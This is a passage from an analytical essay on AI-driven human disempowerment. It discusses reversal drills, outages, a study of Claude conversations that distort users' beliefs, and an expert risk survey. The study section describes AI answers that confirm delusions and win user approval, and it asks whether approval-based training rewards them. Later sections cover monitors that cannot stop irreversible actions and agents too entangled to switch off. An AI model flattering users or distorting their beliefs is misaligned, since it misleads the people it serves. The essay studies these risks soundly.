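A reversal drill tests that directly. The organisation stops using AI for a set task, and observers record how much work staff complete, how many errors they make, how long they take to reach an acceptable standard, and what the drill costs. One drill provides little evidence, but a series of drills comes closer to testing step 4 than anything else in the table.

No organisation seems to publish regular results of this kind for AI, but outages have provided unplanned tests of dependence on ordinary software. In 2019 a ransomware attack forced the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro to run many of its plants by hand. It kept operating, at a cost of roughly $70 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days, while some rivals were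 close to normal within a day or two. The same fault hit them all, so the difference in recovery was largely due to the airlines themselves, and a drill can reveal such differences in advance.

Institutions sometimes recover a skill they have let go. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable GPS. This example slightly supports the corrective view, but the reversal took well over a decade, and the Academy could still find people who knew how to navigate this way.

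A drill score measured as a share of normal output can fall even when staff have lost no ability. Suppose an insurer's staff can handle 700 claims a day without AI. If the company normally handles 1,000 a day with AI, the drill will show 70 per cent of normal output. If AI later raises normal output to 2,000, the same staff with the same skills will score 35 per cent. The company has still become more dependent on AI if its customers now need all 2,000 claims handled. Observers should therefore report both the staff's absolute output and the shortfall against what people need.

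A drill can also overstate how well an organisation could work without AI. Managers may choose a quiet week, call in retired staff or build up stocks beforehand, and the company's suppliers will still be using AI. The organisations that volunteer are probably the best prepared, and the drill itself helps maintain skills. A fair test would cover a random selection of organisations, and sometimes a whole supply chain at once. Even then, it would measure only whether people could go back to working without AI, not whether they would accept the disadvantage of doing so while their rivals kept using it. The model of skill and delegation suggests that the second question is harder.

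### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest direct study of how individuals defer to AI, covering 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Its researchers, who include Duvenaud, define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who has GPS is no more disempowered for being unable to navigate by the stars.

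The researchers had Claude models rate each conversation for its potential to have these effects. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it.

| What the ratings found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state | 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% | 1,300 |
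| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the second row would mean 76,000 cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

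Rare events are hard for any classifier to count. This study's classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. If it wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. But the count of actual harm is probably too low, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

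The study also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent, in over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the trend. The rise could support the catastrophe view, but it could also reflect a change in who leaves ratings. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users may have complained about them less, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

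One result bears on step 2. Users gave more approval than average to conversations with this potential for disempowerment, so a company that trained its models to win approval might produce more of them, win more approval and repeat the cycle. To test part of that loop, the researchers took 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and picked the ones favoured by a model of the kind Anthropic uses in training. The chosen answers were neither much more nor much less disempowering than the rest, so the training signal neither drove nor restrained the loop in that test.

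The study's main limitation for the dispute over catastrophe is that it filtered out purely technical use and looked at single conversations, so a company that let agents take over its purchasing would hardly show up in the data. It could still become a useful measure, because the researchers published their prompts and other AI companies could run the same ratings every year on a random sample. If the rates fell after the problem became public, that would be modest evidence of correction.

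### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, 109 of whom claimed expertise in multi-agent risk. The survey's definition of that risk included conflict, collusion, cascading failures and selection pressures.

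Multi-agent risk was not among the five most severe of the 24 risks, nor among the five that most worried the whole panel. Even so, the experts who rated it put the chance of a catastrophe from it by 2030 at between 5 and 10 per cent, assuming that companies and governments made pragmatic efforts to reduce it. (This range follows from two of the study's results. With such efforts, every risk stayed at 5 per cent or more, and only five others stayed above 10.)

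The panel also estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by competitive races between developers or states from about 17 to 7 per cent. For catastrophe caused by the concentration of power, the estimate fell only from 18 to 11 per cent. So these experts thought people could do quite a lot about racing, as the corrective view predicts, but less about the concentration of power.

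The survey results are weak evidence. A "catastrophe" in the survey could be a loss of just over $100 billion, far short of step 5. The forecasts covered only five years, and most of the gradual scenarios take longer. Saeri and colleagues also note that their panelists were specialists with no record of accurate forecasting, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

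The arithmetic gives another reason for doubt. If 24 independent risks each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 71 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks probably overlap, and say they didn't ask the panel for a combined figure. But the overlap would have to be very large to bring the total down to a figure most of the panel would probably endorse.

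Estimates elsewhere vary just as widely. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that produced an estimate of roughly 3 per cent for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. Duvenaud told Wilbin that the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 was 70 to 80 per cent. These are different outcomes, but no track record shows whose judgement to trust on either. Experts have never seen an event of this kind, so any agreement among them is mostly evidence that they have read the same arguments.

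The panellists' reasons are more useful than their numbers. One panellist feared that people would come to rely on millions of interacting agents so heavily that nobody could turn them off to find a fault. Another saw multi-agent systems as a catalyst for other risks, which ordinary controls on each system could reduce. Reversal drills, in which operators practise turning the agents off, would test the first claim. Comparing incident rates before and after new controls would test the second.

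### Evidence that arrives too late

For step 4, the only conclusive proof that people cannot reverse a change is that they try everything and fail, and by then the proof is no use to them. A low reading on a measure of influence proves much less, because Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people cannot recover from it. Of two countries with the same reading today, one might recover within a decade and the other might never recover.

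Sahoo goes further and argues that people would notice their disempowerment only once it had become irreversible, because each step would look like a sensible response to circumstances. This might be true, but it makes the catastrophe view very hard to test, because calm can't count against a view that predicts calm right up to the end. Someone who holds that view should say in advance which result would change their mind, such as five years of drills with no rise in cost. Someone who holds the corrective view should do the same, because "society will adapt" is no easier to refute.

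For sudden harms, the difficulty is partly mathematical. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if monitoring cannot intercept an irreversible action, better monitoring does not change the chance of eventually suffering it. For example, an action with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 26 per cent chance of happening within 30 years, with or without monitoring. Removing half the opportunities for it cuts that to 14 per cent. Their conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and it applies less well to gradual change, where early detection can still help because people could reverse the many steps one at a time.

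How early the evidence must arrive depends on how long the response takes. The water company described earlier had to notice its problem within about three years, which is just long enough for a yearly drill to show a trend. A national statistic that changes slowly and for many reasons would not show the problem in time, and managers who waited for it would learn of the problem only after losing the staff who could fix it. They would do better to decide beforehand what will trigger a response, for instance by agreeing to start training new operators as soon as two drills in a row each take longer than the one before.
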